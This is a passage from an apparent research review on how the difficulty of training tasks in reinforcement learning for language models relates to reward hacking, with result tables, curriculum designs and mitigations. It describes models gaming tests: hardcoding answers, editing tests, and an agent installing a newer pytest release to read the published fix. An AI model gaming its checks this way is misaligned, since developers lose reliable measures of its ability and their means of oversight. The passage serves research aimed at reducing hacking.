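| Qwen3-4B | 34.2 | 29.5 | 26.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 39.4 | 34.9 | 24.3 | 8.3 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 37.3 | 36.2 | 28.5 | 14.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.3 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 36.5 |

(The paper's abstract mentions gains of up to 47%, but no gain in its tables exceeds 40.3 points.)

Training on the hardest tenth gave the best results every time, though it beat training on a random tenth by only one to five points. It also gave the best results on a puzzle about tracking seven objects as people swap them. However, the hardest tenth of the 125 training puzzles is just 12, so each model practiced the same 12 puzzles about 83 times.

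Pikus and colleagues attribute the result to how often each set produced mixed groups. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, mixed groups appeared in 34% of steps on the hardest problems, 19% on random ones and 4% on the easiest. They suggest that the model stops learning from easy examples because it soon solves them every time. But a tenth of GSM8K is 747 problems, so the model saw each one only once or twice. It therefore probably solved most of the easiest problems reliably from the start.

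Every run had the same number of steps, including steps that taught nothing, so the hardest set gave Qwen3-4B about 340 useful updates and the random set about 190. Yet the random set produced 86% of the hardest set's gain. With dynamic sampling, both sets would provide the same number of useful updates, and the hardest set's lead might shrink or disappear.

The paper doesn't report how many of the "hardest" problems the model never solved in its five attempts, and it may have been all of them. In a related experiment with 1,000 GSM8K problems, Qwen3-4B had a pass rate below 25% on 409, meaning at most one success in five attempts. The bottom tenth could easily consist of problems with no successes. But the hardest problems can't all have been impossible for the model, since it would then have had no mixed groups to learn from. If the model solves a problem 20% of the time, it still has a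 one in three chance of failing five times in a row.

The problems were also easy by the standards of other research. When *VeriGate* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for one pass through each dataset, the model never earned a reward on 280 GSM8K problems, compared with 2,969 problems from MATH, whose standard training set is about the same size. *POPE* (2026) calls a problem hard only if the model's chance of solving it stays near zero even with up to 128 attempts.

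Some of the "hard" problems may not have been hard. Before training, Qwen3-4B failed at least four of five tries on 41% of a set of grade-school problems, which is odd because it solved five of 15 problems from AIME 2025, a difficult competition, when it had eight tries at each. Perhaps it often ran out of space or wrote its answer in a form that the grader couldn't read. Training would then have taught it mainly to finish its answers properly, and any problem with a few such failures can teach that. This would explain why training on random problems worked almost as well, but the paper doesn't break the failures down by cause.

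The related experiment also shows what a higher threshold can cost. Pikus and colleagues trained three models on all 1,000 problems, on only those with a pass rate of at least 25%, or on only those below it:

| Model | All 1,000 problems | Only 25% and above | Only below 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 85% | 80% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B | 77% | 70% | 84% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85% | 72% | 86% |

The middle column shows the results that a filter requiring two successes in five attempts would have produced. It would have removed 34% to 41% of the problems and lowered the models' test accuracy by 5 to 13 points compared with no filter.

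### Small models without the hard problems

In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026) found no such benefit from harder problems. They trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 on four subjects from MATH, whose problems range in difficulty from level 1 to level 5. Each model trained either on all levels or only on levels 1 to 3, which took about 45% as many steps.

| Model | Test accuracy after levels 1–3 | Test accuracy after all levels |
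|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 21.5% | 18.7% |
| 1.5B | 38.4% | 36.6% |
| 3B | 46.9% | 47.0% |

The 1.5B model did better even on hard test problems when it was trained without hard problems. It averaged 14.9% on level 5 problems across the four subjects, compared with 12.5% after training on the full set. Shorter training doesn't explain this. When Yadav and colleagues trained the model on a random sample of all levels, with as many problems as the easier set, it did worse than with the full set.

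The result is less consistent for the 3B model. Its average at level 4 was also higher after the easier training (38.1% against 36.7%), but only its algebra score rose, and its scores in the other three subjects fell slightly. At level 1, it did better after training on all levels (75.8% against 70.9%).

Yadav and colleagues conclude that models this small lack the capacity to learn from the hardest problems, which only add noise to the updates. But part of the noise may come from their reward. A wrong answer at level 5 loses 2.3 points if the grader can parse it and 6 points if it can't, so four failed attempts can earn different rewards, and GRPO reinforces the parseable ones. With a plain pass-or-fail reward, all four would earn the same reward, so the model would learn nothing from them and they would add no noise.

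Hard problems were also unlikely to be useful in this set-up. Each group had only four rollouts, so a problem with a 10% pass rate produced a mixed group about a third of the time. Answers were limited to 768 tokens, and 18% of the 1.5B model's answers at level 5 contained no readable result.

Another of their comparisons seems to favor easy problems even more strongly, but the gap may have little to do with difficulty. On MATH problems with numerical answers, a 1.5B model trained on GSM8K scored 44.6%, against 39.0% for one trained on all levels of MATH. The GSM8K run also had a learning rate more than three times as high and made two passes through its data instead of one.

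Yadav and colleagues expect the pattern to reverse in models with 70 billion parameters or more, which they didn't test.

### Removing both extremes

Bae and colleagues tested their theory by filtering during training. They used Qwen2.5-3B, competition problems and 16 rollouts per problem. At each step, the program discarded groups whose pass rate fell outside a chosen range and kept sampling until it had 16 problems. The scores are averages over five math benchmarks:

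| Groups kept | Average score |
|---|---|
| All (plain GRPO) | 26.3 |
| All except those with no success | 24.9 |
| All except those with no failure | 24.2 |
| Only mixed groups | 27.3 |
| Pass rate between 10% and 90% | 28.4 |
| Pass rate between 20% and 80% | 29.8 |
| Pass rate between 30% and 70% | 30.1 |
| Pass rate between 40% and 60% | 29.9 |

(The benchmark scores printed for "only mixed groups" average 28.1, so the paper contains a misprint there.)

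Discarding only the all-failed groups lowered the score by 1.4 points, but this is weak evidence of harm because one AIME problem and three AMC problems account for nearly all of the drop. There was also little reason to expect the filter to help, since it could replace an all-failed group with one in which every attempt passed, and the model learns nothing from either kind.

The best range, 30% to 70%, keeps only groups with five to 11 successes. A task with a 10% pass rate falls in that range on fewer than 2% of visits, so this filter excludes almost all the rarely solved tasks. It still beat the filter that kept every mixed group by 2.8 points, and a 7B model gained 1.9 points from the same change. Those margins are small too, and solving five more AMC problems accounts for 1.2 of the 7B model's 1.9 points. But in the 3B runs, all four narrower ranges did better than keeping every mixed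 group, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the hardest solvable tasks teach the most per update.

Each filter in the comparison got the same number of problems per update, no matter how many rollouts it took to find them. Narrow ranges discard more groups, and Bae and colleagues note that the 40% to 60% range can make training take longer overall.

The timing of the filter also mattered. When Bae and colleagues measured the model's pass rates once, before training, and kept only problems between 20% and 80%, the score was 26.3, the same as without a filter. Using the same range but measuring at every step raised the score to 29.8. One likely reason is that a filter applied once permanently removes problems that would have reached medium difficulty later.

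*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* gives more support for keeping rarely solved problems. The researchers built three training sets from the MATH problems a model solved at least once in two, four or eight attempts. Each larger set contains the smaller ones and adds problems the model solves less often. Scores almost always rose with the size of the set. The larger sets are also more varied, which could explain some of the improvement.

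### Problems that a model solves but doesn't learn

A model can also solve a problem now and then without getting much better at it. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) studied math problems that small models solved less than 10% of the time before training. They call such a problem unlearnable if the model earned some reward on it during training but still solved it less than 10% of the time at the end. They trained each model three times and counted a problem as unlearnable or learnable only if it got that label in all three runs. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, 30% of the hard problems were unlearnable and 26% learnable, while 24% earned no reward in at least one run.

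More successes didn't close the gap between learnable and unlearnable problems. Chen and colleagues made every group contain exactly one correct answer and seven wrong ones, reusing earlier correct answers where necessary. This slowed learning on the learnable problems, but the unlearnable ones still lagged behind. Using groups of 64 rollouts didn't close the gap, and neither did training directly on correct solutions.

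Flawed reasoning behind the correct answers may explain it. A language model that graded this reasoning gave lower scores on unlearnable problems than on learnable ones. One problem was to find the volume of a region whose coordinates can't be negative. The model solving it described a square with negative coordinates, multiplied its area by an unrelated quantity and arrived at the right answer, 32. A checker that looks only at the final answer gives this solution the same reward as a sound one.

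Some tasks that a model appears to solve rarely are ones it can't solve but occasionally answers correctly by luck, so their measured pass rate overstates how often the model actually solves them. Reinforcing a lucky answer teaches the model little that helps on other tasks. When training continued for longer, the reward on some unlearnable problems jumped, but performance on separate validation problems fell at the same time.

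Chakma and colleagues, who also found these labels unreliable, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B and concluded that "unlearnable" is too strong. The average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.042 per 100 steps on the hard problems labeled unlearnable, compared with 0.112 on the hard problems labeled learnable and 0.380 on easy ones. The uncertainty range for the unlearnable problems, 0.026 to 0.059, excludes zero. Some of the gap between the two hard groups may exist because they are defined by how well the model does at the end of training.

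The unlearnable problems also gave the model fewer chances to learn. On average, each produced 2.1 mixed groups per run, compared with 3.1 for a learnable problem and 5.3 for an easy one. Dividing each slope by these numbers shrinks the learnable problems' lead from 2.7 times to 1.8 times, so having fewer mixed groups explains only part of the difference. Of the unlearnable problems that Chakma and colleagues examined, 22% produced at least as many mixed groups as the average learnable problem and still improved slowly.

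Chakma and colleagues found that removing hard problems made little difference to the finished model's test accuracy. They tried two ways of selecting hard problems, which removed 5% and 28% of the usable training signal, and also removed equal numbers of random problems. With five runs for each selection, accuracy differed by less than one point. They caution that the experiment couldn't reliably detect differences that small. But it makes a loss like the 5 to 13 points on GSM8K unlikely for this model and dataset.

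### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how difficult the training set is for the model. Qwen3-4B could already solve many GSM8K problems reliably, so it learned mostly from the ones it often failed. In the MATH experiments, the smallest model solved only about 5% of level-5 problems even after training, so the hardest problems mostly produced groups of failures. The Llama model lies in between. It started weaker on GSM8K than the other models, and even the easiest tenth of its problems produced mixed groups in 21% of steps. As a result, the choice of problems changed its gain by less than four points.

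The answer also depended on what each experiment held fixed. Pikus and colleagues fixed the number of examples and steps, which favors problems that keep producing mixed groups. Bae and colleagues filled every batch with groups from the chosen range, which removes that advantage but leaves out the compute needed to find those groups. Yadav and colleagues made one pass through the remaining problems, so dropping the hard ones also cut the number of steps by more than half.

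Rarely solved tasks need many rollouts to produce one mixed group, which matters when the total number of rollouts is fixed. The next table shows the average number needed, with 16 rollouts per group. The last column shows the share of mixed groups that contain a hack, assuming the model hacks once in 1,000 attempts on every task.

| Honest pass rate | Rollouts per mixed group | Mixed groups that contain a hack |
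|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 1,010 | 100% |
| 1% | 99 | 9.8% |
| 2% | 56 | 5.5% |
| 10% | 20 | 1.9% |
| 50% | 16 | 1.6% |

A developer with plenty of tasks and limited compute can therefore drop those with a pass rate of 1% or 2% and lose little learning, and the mixed groups that remain will be less likely to contain a hack. If good tasks are scarce, the extra rollouts may be worthwhile. Raising the threshold above 10% hardly lowers the share of groups with a hack and starts to remove the kind of problems that taught the most on GSM8K. If models hack more often on tasks they mostly fail, the shares in the upper rows would be higher, which would strengthen the case for a low threshold but not for a high one.

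## Why do curricula aimed at medium difficulty keep near-impossible tasks?

A developer can aim training at tasks the model solves about half the time and still have many in the pool that it almost never solves. New tasks vary in difficulty, so some are far beyond the model's current ability. Difficulty estimates based on a few rollouts are also wrong for some tasks, and tasks with broken tests never become easy enough to retire. The effect on reward hacking depends on how often the model attempts these tasks and whether any attempt passes.

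### One curriculum, step by step

Most of these curricula estimate each task's pass rate, favor tasks with intermediate rates, drop those the model has mastered and add harder ones. They measure difficulty in different ways. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) sorts problems into five bands by the current model's success rate, and compares a curriculum that moves through the bands with one that stays in the third. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025) labels difficulty for its vision-language models by combining human ratings with test results from several existing models or earlier versions of the same model, then updates the labels with results from training.

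Fatemi (2026), in *Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training*, describes a simple version in enough detail to follow:

1. Each problem has a priority of p(1 − p), the variance of its reward. After one group of eight rollouts, four successes give a priority of 0.25, two or six give 0.19, and one or seven give 0.11.
2. The program takes the four problems with the highest priorities, and the model makes eight attempts at each.
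3. GRPO updates the model.
4. The program adds the new results to a moving average of each problem's pass rate, recalculates the priority and puts the problem back in the queue.
5. Problems with a pass rate of 0 go into an unsolved pool, and those with a pass rate of 1 go into a solved pool. Every ten steps, the model retries three unsolved problems and one solved problem, and any with mixed results return to the queue.

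Untried problems start with a priority of 0.2, which puts them behind problems the model has solved in three to five of eight attempts but ahead of the rest. One batch in eight is drawn at random from the queue so that the model doesn't practice only a few high-priority problems.

Fatemi tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with 1,000 math problems. A stronger model, Qwen3-30B, solved each of them more than half the time, so few can have had wrong reference answers. But the sample was drawn to match a larger collection in which over 60% of the problems were ones the 7B model never or almost never solved. During 250 training steps, no problem reached the solved pool, while the unsolved pool grew almost linearly. More than 600 problems were still untried at the end, partly because training kept returning to problems the model solved about half the time.

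The model nearly always scored higher on two math benchmarks than a model trained on randomly chosen problems. But Fatemi didn't repeat the runs with different seeds, and in longer runs the scores fluctuated without much further improvement.

### Held, sampled and learned from

Fatemi's curriculum keeps near-impossible problems in its collection but spends few rollouts on them once they have failed. The share of such tasks in the pool can therefore be much larger than their share of the rollouts, and their share of the updates is smaller still:

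| Method | Never-solved tasks held | When the model attempts them |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | All | Whenever their turn comes |
| Dynamic sampling | All | Whenever their turn comes |
| Zhao and colleagues' difficulty predictor | All | When the predicted pass rate is 20% to 80% |
| Fatemi's priorities | All | On the first visit and at retests |
| One-time removal | Only those that passed the screen by luck | Whenever their turn comes |

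In all of these methods, the reward signal comes only from groups in which some attempts succeed and others fail, so a model trained with an online filter can have thousands of tasks in its training set but learn from only a few hundred.

The filters are imperfect. Zhao and colleagues turned theirs off for the first 100 steps because an untrained predictor might discard useful problems. After that, the filter removed on average about half of the prompts that would have produced no signal, so the model still generated rollouts for the other half.

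Retesting can also be slow. At three retests every ten steps, it takes 1,000 steps to get through a pool of 300 unsolved problems. If the model's pass rate on one of them has risen to 5%, a retest with eight rollouts will detect this only about a third of the time. On average, that problem would take about 2,500 steps to return.

An unsolvable task can return only through a hack or a grading error, but if a hack works half the time, the curriculum would give the task the highest possible priority.

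### New tasks around a moving target

Kong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Sampling Criteria in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, model a problem's expected pass rate as a logistic curve:

expected pass rate = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

When difficulty equals ability, the pass rate is 50%. It falls to 1% when difficulty exceeds ability by about 4.6 units. Psychologists use the same kind of curve to score tests, and chess ratings are based on a similar one.

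The curve allows a simple illustration of why near-impossible tasks remain. Suppose a developer adds tasks whose difficulties follow a normal distribution centered on the model's current ability. The share with a pass rate below 1% depends on how widely the difficulties vary:

| Standard deviation of difficulty | Pass rate below 1% | Pass rate between 20% and 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | less than 0.001% | 83% |
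| 2 | 1.1% | 51% |
| 3 | 6.3% | 36% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 27% |

When task difficulty is centered on the model's ability with a standard deviation of 3, about 6% of the tasks are near-impossible however capable the model is, because its chance of solving a task depends only on the gap between difficulty and ability. If the model's ability rises by three units and the tasks stay the same, that share falls to 0.6%, but the model then solves about 30% of the tasks more than 99% of the time. If a developer replaces the whole set with tasks centered on the new ability, the near-impossible share returns to 6%.

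The standard deviation of 3 is an assumption, and the table shows how much the share of near-impossible tasks depends on it. Developers who can produce tasks of predictable difficulty, or who test every new task before adding it, could make that share very small. Real collections can also have a much larger share than the illustration, as Fatemi's did for the 7B model.

Near-impossible tasks can become more common even if nobody adds any. Kong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, using a sampler that tracks the model's ability. After a first pass through the data, half of each batch of 1,024 came from problems rated slightly harder than the model's level and half from slightly easier ones. The share of problems that the model got right on every attempt or wrong on every attempt fell quickly at first but rose slightly late in training. They attribute the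 rise to such problems becoming more common across the dataset, which brought more problems with a pass rate of zero into the harder half.

This probably happens when the sampler runs out of medium-difficulty problems. It needs 512 harder problems for every batch, and once the model has learned most of those just above its level, the next closest are ones it never solves. The method still averaged 45.9% on six math benchmarks, compared with 44.1% for random sampling and 45.5% for dynamic sampling, which took more than twice as long.

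### Noisy and outdated estimates

The sampling noise that hides solvable tasks from a filter can also make near-impossible ones look suitable. Suppose a pool has 600 tasks that the model solves 1% of the time and 400 that it solves half the time. A developer runs the model on each task eight times and keeps the tasks with at least one success and one failure. About 46 of the near-impossible tasks pass, usually because of a single lucky success, along with 397 of the others. The filter removes 92% of the near-impossible tasks, but they still make up about 10% of the training set.

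A narrower range prevents most of these mistakes. If the developer keeps only tasks with two to six successes in eight rollouts, fewer than two of the 600 near-impossible tasks should get through. Noise is therefore a good explanation for why such tasks pass a rule that accepts any mixed result, but not for why they pass a strict rule with a reasonable number of rollouts.

Kong and colleagues also found noise in the results for problems the model seemed to have mastered. The model solved two problems in all eight attempts on the last visit to each. When they tested it 32 more times on each problem, it solved one every time but the other only 69% of the time. A curriculum that retires a task after one perfect group can therefore drop a task the model still needs to practice. To reduce such errors, Kong and colleagues average each problem's results over all its visits.

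An estimate averaged over a long history falls behind as the model improves. A task whose solve rate has risen from 0% to 40% may still look very hard if most of its recorded attempts are old. Outdated estimates therefore tend to overstate difficulty, and they affect the unsolved pool more than the training batches. The pool then mixes tasks the model still can't solve with tasks it could now learn from.

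Labels from a different model can also err in the opposite direction, by understating difficulty. Medium-difficulty problems chosen using Qwen3-30B's pass rates would have included many that Fatemi's 7B model almost never solves.

### Tasks that can't be retired

Broken tasks remain because a curriculum retires a task when the model solves it reliably, and a model that doesn't reward hack never reliably solves a task whose tests reject correct answers.

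In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 tasks, 50 are broken, or 5%. If the model masters 800 of the solvable tasks and the developer retires them, the broken tasks make up 50 of the remaining 200, or 25%.

Adding new tasks lowers the share of broken ones, but their number still grows. If the developer adds 800 new tasks and 5% of those are also broken, the pool of 1,000 contains 90 broken tasks. After the developer retires and replaces another 800, it contains 130.

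Broken tasks make up a larger share of the shrunken pool, so random sampling gives the model more chances to find a hack. Out of 1,000 visits, about 250 would be to broken tasks, compared with 50 in the original pool. If each visit has 16 rollouts and one attempt in 1,000 produces a hack, the expected number of groups containing a hack on broken tasks rises from about 0.8 to 4. A curriculum that sets unsolved tasks aside would avoid most of this increase, at least until a hack succeeds.

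The SWE-Gym audit suggests that 5% is a low estimate for tasks taken from GitHub. Of the 2,001 tasks whose tests Zhang and colleagues judged in detail, 55% had a test that rejects some correct fixes. Some of these tasks may still be solvable, because other correct fixes may pass. But when they trained a model on the original tasks, the never-solved tasks with faulty tests stayed unsolved, while those that had passed the audit began to earn rewards. This is direct evidence that faulty tasks don't become solvable with training, although the runs lasted only 80 steps.

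Careful review doesn't always catch errors in tasks. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* (2026), an essay by 1a3orn about why models hack, gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems reviewed by expert mathematicians. About a third of its official solutions contained errors. FrontierMath is a test, not a training set, but a model trained on problems with such errors could earn the reward only by getting around the grader.

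Removing the tasks a model never solves gets rid of many broken tasks, but not all of them. Zhang and colleagues replaced all 77 never-solved tasks in a training set of 512 with tasks the model sometimes solved, and 97 of the 512 still had faulty tests. With or without this replacement, about a fifth of the groups that gave a training signal came from sometimes-solved tasks with faulty tests. On those tasks, the reward can depend on whether a patch happens to match a detail not given in the issue.

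The replacement also didn't improve the model's average score on two coding benchmarks. Training on an audited set of the same size and similar difficulty raised its scores by 2.4 and 2.7 points. The audit removed or repaired faulty tasks at every pass rate, including those of medium difficulty. Zhang and colleagues measured coding ability, though, so their results don't show which set would lead to less test gaming.

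### The filters developers report

Some developers deliberately keep very hard tasks but require evidence that a solution is possible. *GLM-4.5* (2025), a report on a large language model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, describes a second training stage on problems that the model failed in eight attempts but solved at least once in 512. The developers also used only problems with verified answers. In an experiment with a smaller model, scores on the AIME 2024 math exam kept rising after the switch to these problems, while the scores of a model that stayed on moderate ones leveled off. This result supports training on problems harder than medium difficulty, but only in mathematics, where answers are relatively easy to verify.

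*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) used an AI agent to create practical tasks, such as planning a trip on a budget. The agent wrote a solution and a program to check it, and revised them until the solution passed. The developers then kept only the tasks that the model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417. Since every task already had a working solution, this filter mainly removed tasks that were possible but too hard for the model.

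*Kimi-Dev* (2025) leaves out unsolved problems at first, then adds some back during training. Its developers began with 1,200 coding problems that the model had solved at least once in 16 attempts. Every 100 steps, they added 500 problems that the current model still failed in all 16. If none of the earlier problems left the set, these additions would make up more than half of it after 300 steps. This gives the model a chance at tasks that a one-time filter would have removed, but it also lets in broken tasks. One of the three sources was SWE-Gym, where most of the tasks that a 9B model never solved had faulty tests.

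For the research organization Epoch AI, Barber and Denain collected the views of 18 people at AI developers and at companies that build training tasks. Several wanted tasks to have a minimum pass rate of about 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. The founder of one task-building company was wary of tasks with a zero pass rate because they might be impossible, but would accept one if a person had solved it without seeing the answer.

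These rules treat near-impossible tasks very differently. The table shows how likely a task is to qualify, assuming that nobody hacks it and the tests are sound:

| Rule | Pass rate 1% | Pass rate 0.1% | Pass rate 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A success in 16 (*Kimi-Dev*, at the start) | 15% | 2% | 0% |
| A success in 64 (Barber and Denain) | 47% | 6% | 0% |
| A success in 100 (*DeepSeek-V3.2*) | 63% | 10% | 0% |
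| A success in 128 (Barber and Denain) | 72% | 12% | 0% |
| No success in 8, then one in 512 (*GLM-4.5*) | 92% | 40% | 0% |
| No success in 16 (*Kimi-Dev*, later additions) | 85% | 98% | 100% |

Requiring at least one success in 128 attempts is much looser than requiring a pass rate of at least 2%, because nearly three quarters of tasks with a 1% pass rate are solved at least once in that many attempts. A pool of tasks can therefore satisfy a developer's rule and still produce mostly failures.

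One of the people Barber and Denain consulted suggested mixing tasks with solve rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because those at 0% become learnable after some training, and discarding tasks once they reach about 70%. This is a reasonable plan if the tasks at 0% are merely hard, but any broken ones would never reach 70% and so would stay in the mix.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, a 2026 paper on math training, also keeps some problems with a zero success rate. It sorts problems by how many attempts the model needs for its first success and labels those unsolved after 256 attempts "Beyond." Training includes the "Beyond" problems near the boundary, to try to extend what the model can solve.

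### Does training at the edge of ability cause hacking?

In *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, 1a3orn suggests that these curricula might make models more inclined to reward hack. 1a3orn argues that the best tasks for making a model more capable are ones it probably fails on a single try but solves within 64 tries, so models spend much of their training failing. Anthropic found that repeated failure activates a pattern associated with desperation, and that this pattern increases hacking.

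Training could reinforce a tendency to cheat even with a perfect grader. A model might lean toward cheating during a long attempt, then find an honest solution and earn the reward. GRPO would reinforce the whole attempt, including whatever had pushed the model toward cheating. As support, 1a3orn cites an experiment in which researchers prompted a model to allow special-casing of incorrect tests, removed every answer that contained special-casing, and trained a model on the rest. The trained model still hacked far more than before.

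Both steps of the argument are uncertain, and 1a3orn calls the essay speculative. The first step overstates how hard the tasks need to be. A model with a 30% pass rate on a task will probably fail on a single try and almost certainly succeed within 64 tries, so the criterion doesn't require a task that the model "fails almost all of the time". The people Barber and Denain consulted mostly described a pass rate of 2% to 3% as a minimum, not a target. In the experiments by Bae and colleagues, the best results came from groups with pass rates between 30% and 70%.

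The second step doesn't apply to tasks with no successes, because GRPO reinforces nothing on them. The effect 1a3orn describes would come from hard tasks that the model occasionally solves. A filter that drops only tasks with a zero pass rate keeps those, so it would do little about long attempts that eventually succeed without cheating.

A reader of the essay questioned whether desperation was the problem, since trying unusual methods is sensible when the usual ones fail. On this view, the concern should be which methods the model is willing to try. 1a3orn replied that the behavior looks more like a frantic search for any way forward than a reconsideration of the task, but admitted being less sure of this part of the essay than of the part about how rarely training rewards a model for saying it is stuck.

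*We need to RL less*, a follow-up post, quotes the argument and proposes easier tasks, which the model would solve in about four tries on average. The effect can be roughly estimated with the logistic illustration. If the typical task has a pass rate of 1.5% and difficulties have a standard deviation of 3, about 45% of tasks have pass rates below 1%. Raising the typical pass rate to 25% cuts that share to about 12%, which is still enough that a developer would need to screen for near-impossible tasks. The post separately recommends making sure that tasks are solvable without hacking.

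Readers of the post objected that easier training would make models less capable. Its author answered that less hacking might make up for the loss in practice, but didn't claim to know. Another reader asked whether anyone had compared training on tasks with a 25% pass rate to training on tasks with a 1.5% pass rate, and gave an example with invented numbers. If each easy task produced a tenth of the learning but only a hundredth of the misalignment, training on ten times as many would produce the same ability with a tenth of the misalignment. Nobody in the discussion named a study that had measured either ratio.

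## Can hard tasks be kept without rewarding test gaming?

Developers have at least four ways to keep a task that a model never solves without teaching the model to hack it. If the task is too hard for now, they can give the model help during training. If it has a loophole or a faulty test, they can repair it. If nobody could solve it, they can still use it to train the model to report the problem, or to measure how often the model cheats.

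| Approach | Honest pass rate (p) | Hack rate (h) | Reward for an honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help the model during training | Rises if the task is solvable | The loophole stays open | None |
| Repair the environment | Rises if the tests rejected correct answers | Falls | None |
| Reward a report that the task can't be done | Falls if the model gives up too early | Should fall, because reports compete with hacks | Up to the full reward |
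| Set the task aside and retest it | Rises only through practice on other tasks | Becomes visible, but hacks earn nothing | None |

Developers can combine any of these approaches with a detector and penalize or discard the rollouts it flags. This protects training only from the hacks it detects.

### Replaying part of a success

One form of help is to start the model partway through a task. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this using the model's own successes. If a coding agent solves a task in one of eight attempts, the program saves that attempt, replays its first steps and lets the model continue from there. If the successful attempt took 40 steps and the replayed share is 50%, new attempts start with the repository as it was after step 20. Training reinforces only the steps the model takes after that point. The program adjusts the replayed share to keep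 the pass rate of new attempts near 50%. For tasks the model nearly always solves, it makes them harder by replaying the start of a failed attempt instead.

In a math run, problems that a 4B model solved once in eight attempts reached an average pass rate of 48.5% when it began from a replayed start. On SWE-bench Verified, a 14B model trained with replays peaked at 29.5%, compared with 27.4% for the baseline, and it matched the baseline's best score after 66 hours instead of 133. The benchmark doesn't provide replayed starts, so the gain persisted without them. But the 2.1-point gain is only about ten of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and the averages come from testing one training run several times, rather than from several training runs.

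Little of the benefit of replay may come from rarely solved tasks. In the 4B run, replaying only on those tasks cut the steps to convergence from 211 to 186. Replaying on nearly always solved tasks as well cut them to 110.

Zhu and colleagues discard groups in which every attempt fails, since there is no success to replay. The method could also spread hacks. If the only success in a group of eight was a hack, and the replay stops just before the model edits the tests, the new attempts start at the point where the model was about to cheat. Several of them may then edit the tests too, and GRPO would reinforce each one that does. A developer should therefore check that a success is not a hack before replaying it.

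When a model never solves a problem, training can start it partway through a known solution. *POPE* gives the model just enough of the solution's opening to succeed once, and trains on equal numbers of problems with and without the opening. The model gradually learned to solve problems without an opening that ordinary training had failed to teach it. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) found that models improved on problems without an opening even when every training problem came with one. On hard problems, its method reached three times the final training reward of the strongest alternative. However, the method got its openings by sampling the base model until the model succeeded, so it also needs a pass rate above zero.

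### Hints and teacher solutions

A hint reveals less than the opening of a solution. *Beacon* (2026), a method for visual reasoning, uses hints for problems on which every attempt fails. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solves the problem and writes a hint that leaves out the answer. The model in training tries again with the hint, but *Beacon* removes the hint from the prompt before the update, so the update makes the successful attempt more likely in response to the original question alone.

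The choice of hint matters. In *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026), training with randomly chosen hints averaged 59.8% on four math benchmarks, compared with 55.7% for GRPO and 55.2% for training with the top-ranked hints. Longer hints aren't reliably better either. *Hint Tuning* (2026) gave a model more and more steps of a worked solution, and on 68% to 75% of problems, extra steps sometimes turned a success back into a failure.

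A hint can also help a model answer correctly without teaching it to solve the task unaided. If the hint names the line of code to change, the model can fix the bug without learning how to find it. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows mathematically that success with a hint carries over better to the original question when it depends less on the hint. The method therefore trains a separate model to write hints and rewards it for hints that produce this less dependent kind of success.

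*Distill Where You Fail* (Han, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger teacher model more directly. The student model trains with GRPO as usual on groups of attempts with mixed results. When all eight attempts fail, it learns to imitate a correct solution the teacher wrote in advance. The teacher also rates individual tokens in the student's failed attempts, and these ratings count for more on problems the teacher solves reliably.

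A 1.7B student averaged 55.4 on four math benchmarks with this method and 51.6 with GRPO. On two coding benchmarks, it averaged 67.1 with this method and 60.0 with GRPO. The student took these tests without the teacher, so these gains also remained once the help was removed. Imitating whole solutions contributed about two points of the math gain. In the same comparison, RL-ZVP, the method that penalizes failures without a teacher, scored below GRPO in math for all three students. This weakens Le and colleagues' case for RL-ZVP.

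With a 3B student and a 14B teacher, the extra work took about 12 hours of a run that lasted roughly two and a half days.

Zhu, Han and their colleagues measured accuracy but not hacking. A higher p should weaken hacks, but the help may not arrive when it is needed. Han and colleagues use the teacher, and *Beacon* gives hints, only when every attempt fails. A single successful hack gives the group mixed rewards, so GRPO reinforces the hack and the model gets no help. This matters little while hacks are rare. If the model hacks once in 1,000 attempts, more than 99% of eight-rollout groups on an unsolved task still get help, which gives p time to rise, but that share falls to 43% if it hacks once in ten.

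A teacher can also pass on its own hacks. Han and colleagues keep the shortest of the teacher's correct solutions, and on a task with weak tests, the shortest passing solution may be a hardcoded answer. If the task is impossible, a teacher that doesn't game the tests has no solution to pass on, and p stays at zero.

### Closing the loopholes

Repairing the environment lowers the hack rate directly. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on two models trained mostly on coding tasks, describes how the company did this. Its agents sometimes looked up a published fix instead of working one out. One agent, asked to fix a bug in the testing tool pytest, installed a newer release and read the fix there. Xiaomi responded in four steps:

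1. It removed build logs, leftover patches and compiled files that could reveal the solution, deleted the later Git history and restricted network access.
2. It gave an agent examples of earlier exploits and had it search every environment for these and for new ones.
3. It repaired the weaknesses the agent found and ran the agent again, until the agent found no working exploit in any environment.
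4. It kept auditing rollouts during training, in case the model found something the agent had missed.

Where Reflection dropped the tasks that its adversarial agent cheated on, Xiaomi repaired them, so the model could still learn from them.

After each round of cleaning, Xiaomi measured the share of environments that the agent could still exploit. That share had to end at zero because the cleaning continued until it did. Rollouts with a confirmed hack stayed below 2% of the total throughout the final run, but that figure excludes hacks the grader missed. The effect of the cleaning is also unclear, because confirmed hacks earned no reward in the same run and Xiaomi gives no comparison with uncleaned environments. Xiaomi also reports, without figures, that the agent found many exploits the company had never seen in training, and that examples of corrected hacking in an earlier training stage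 improved the model's behavior.

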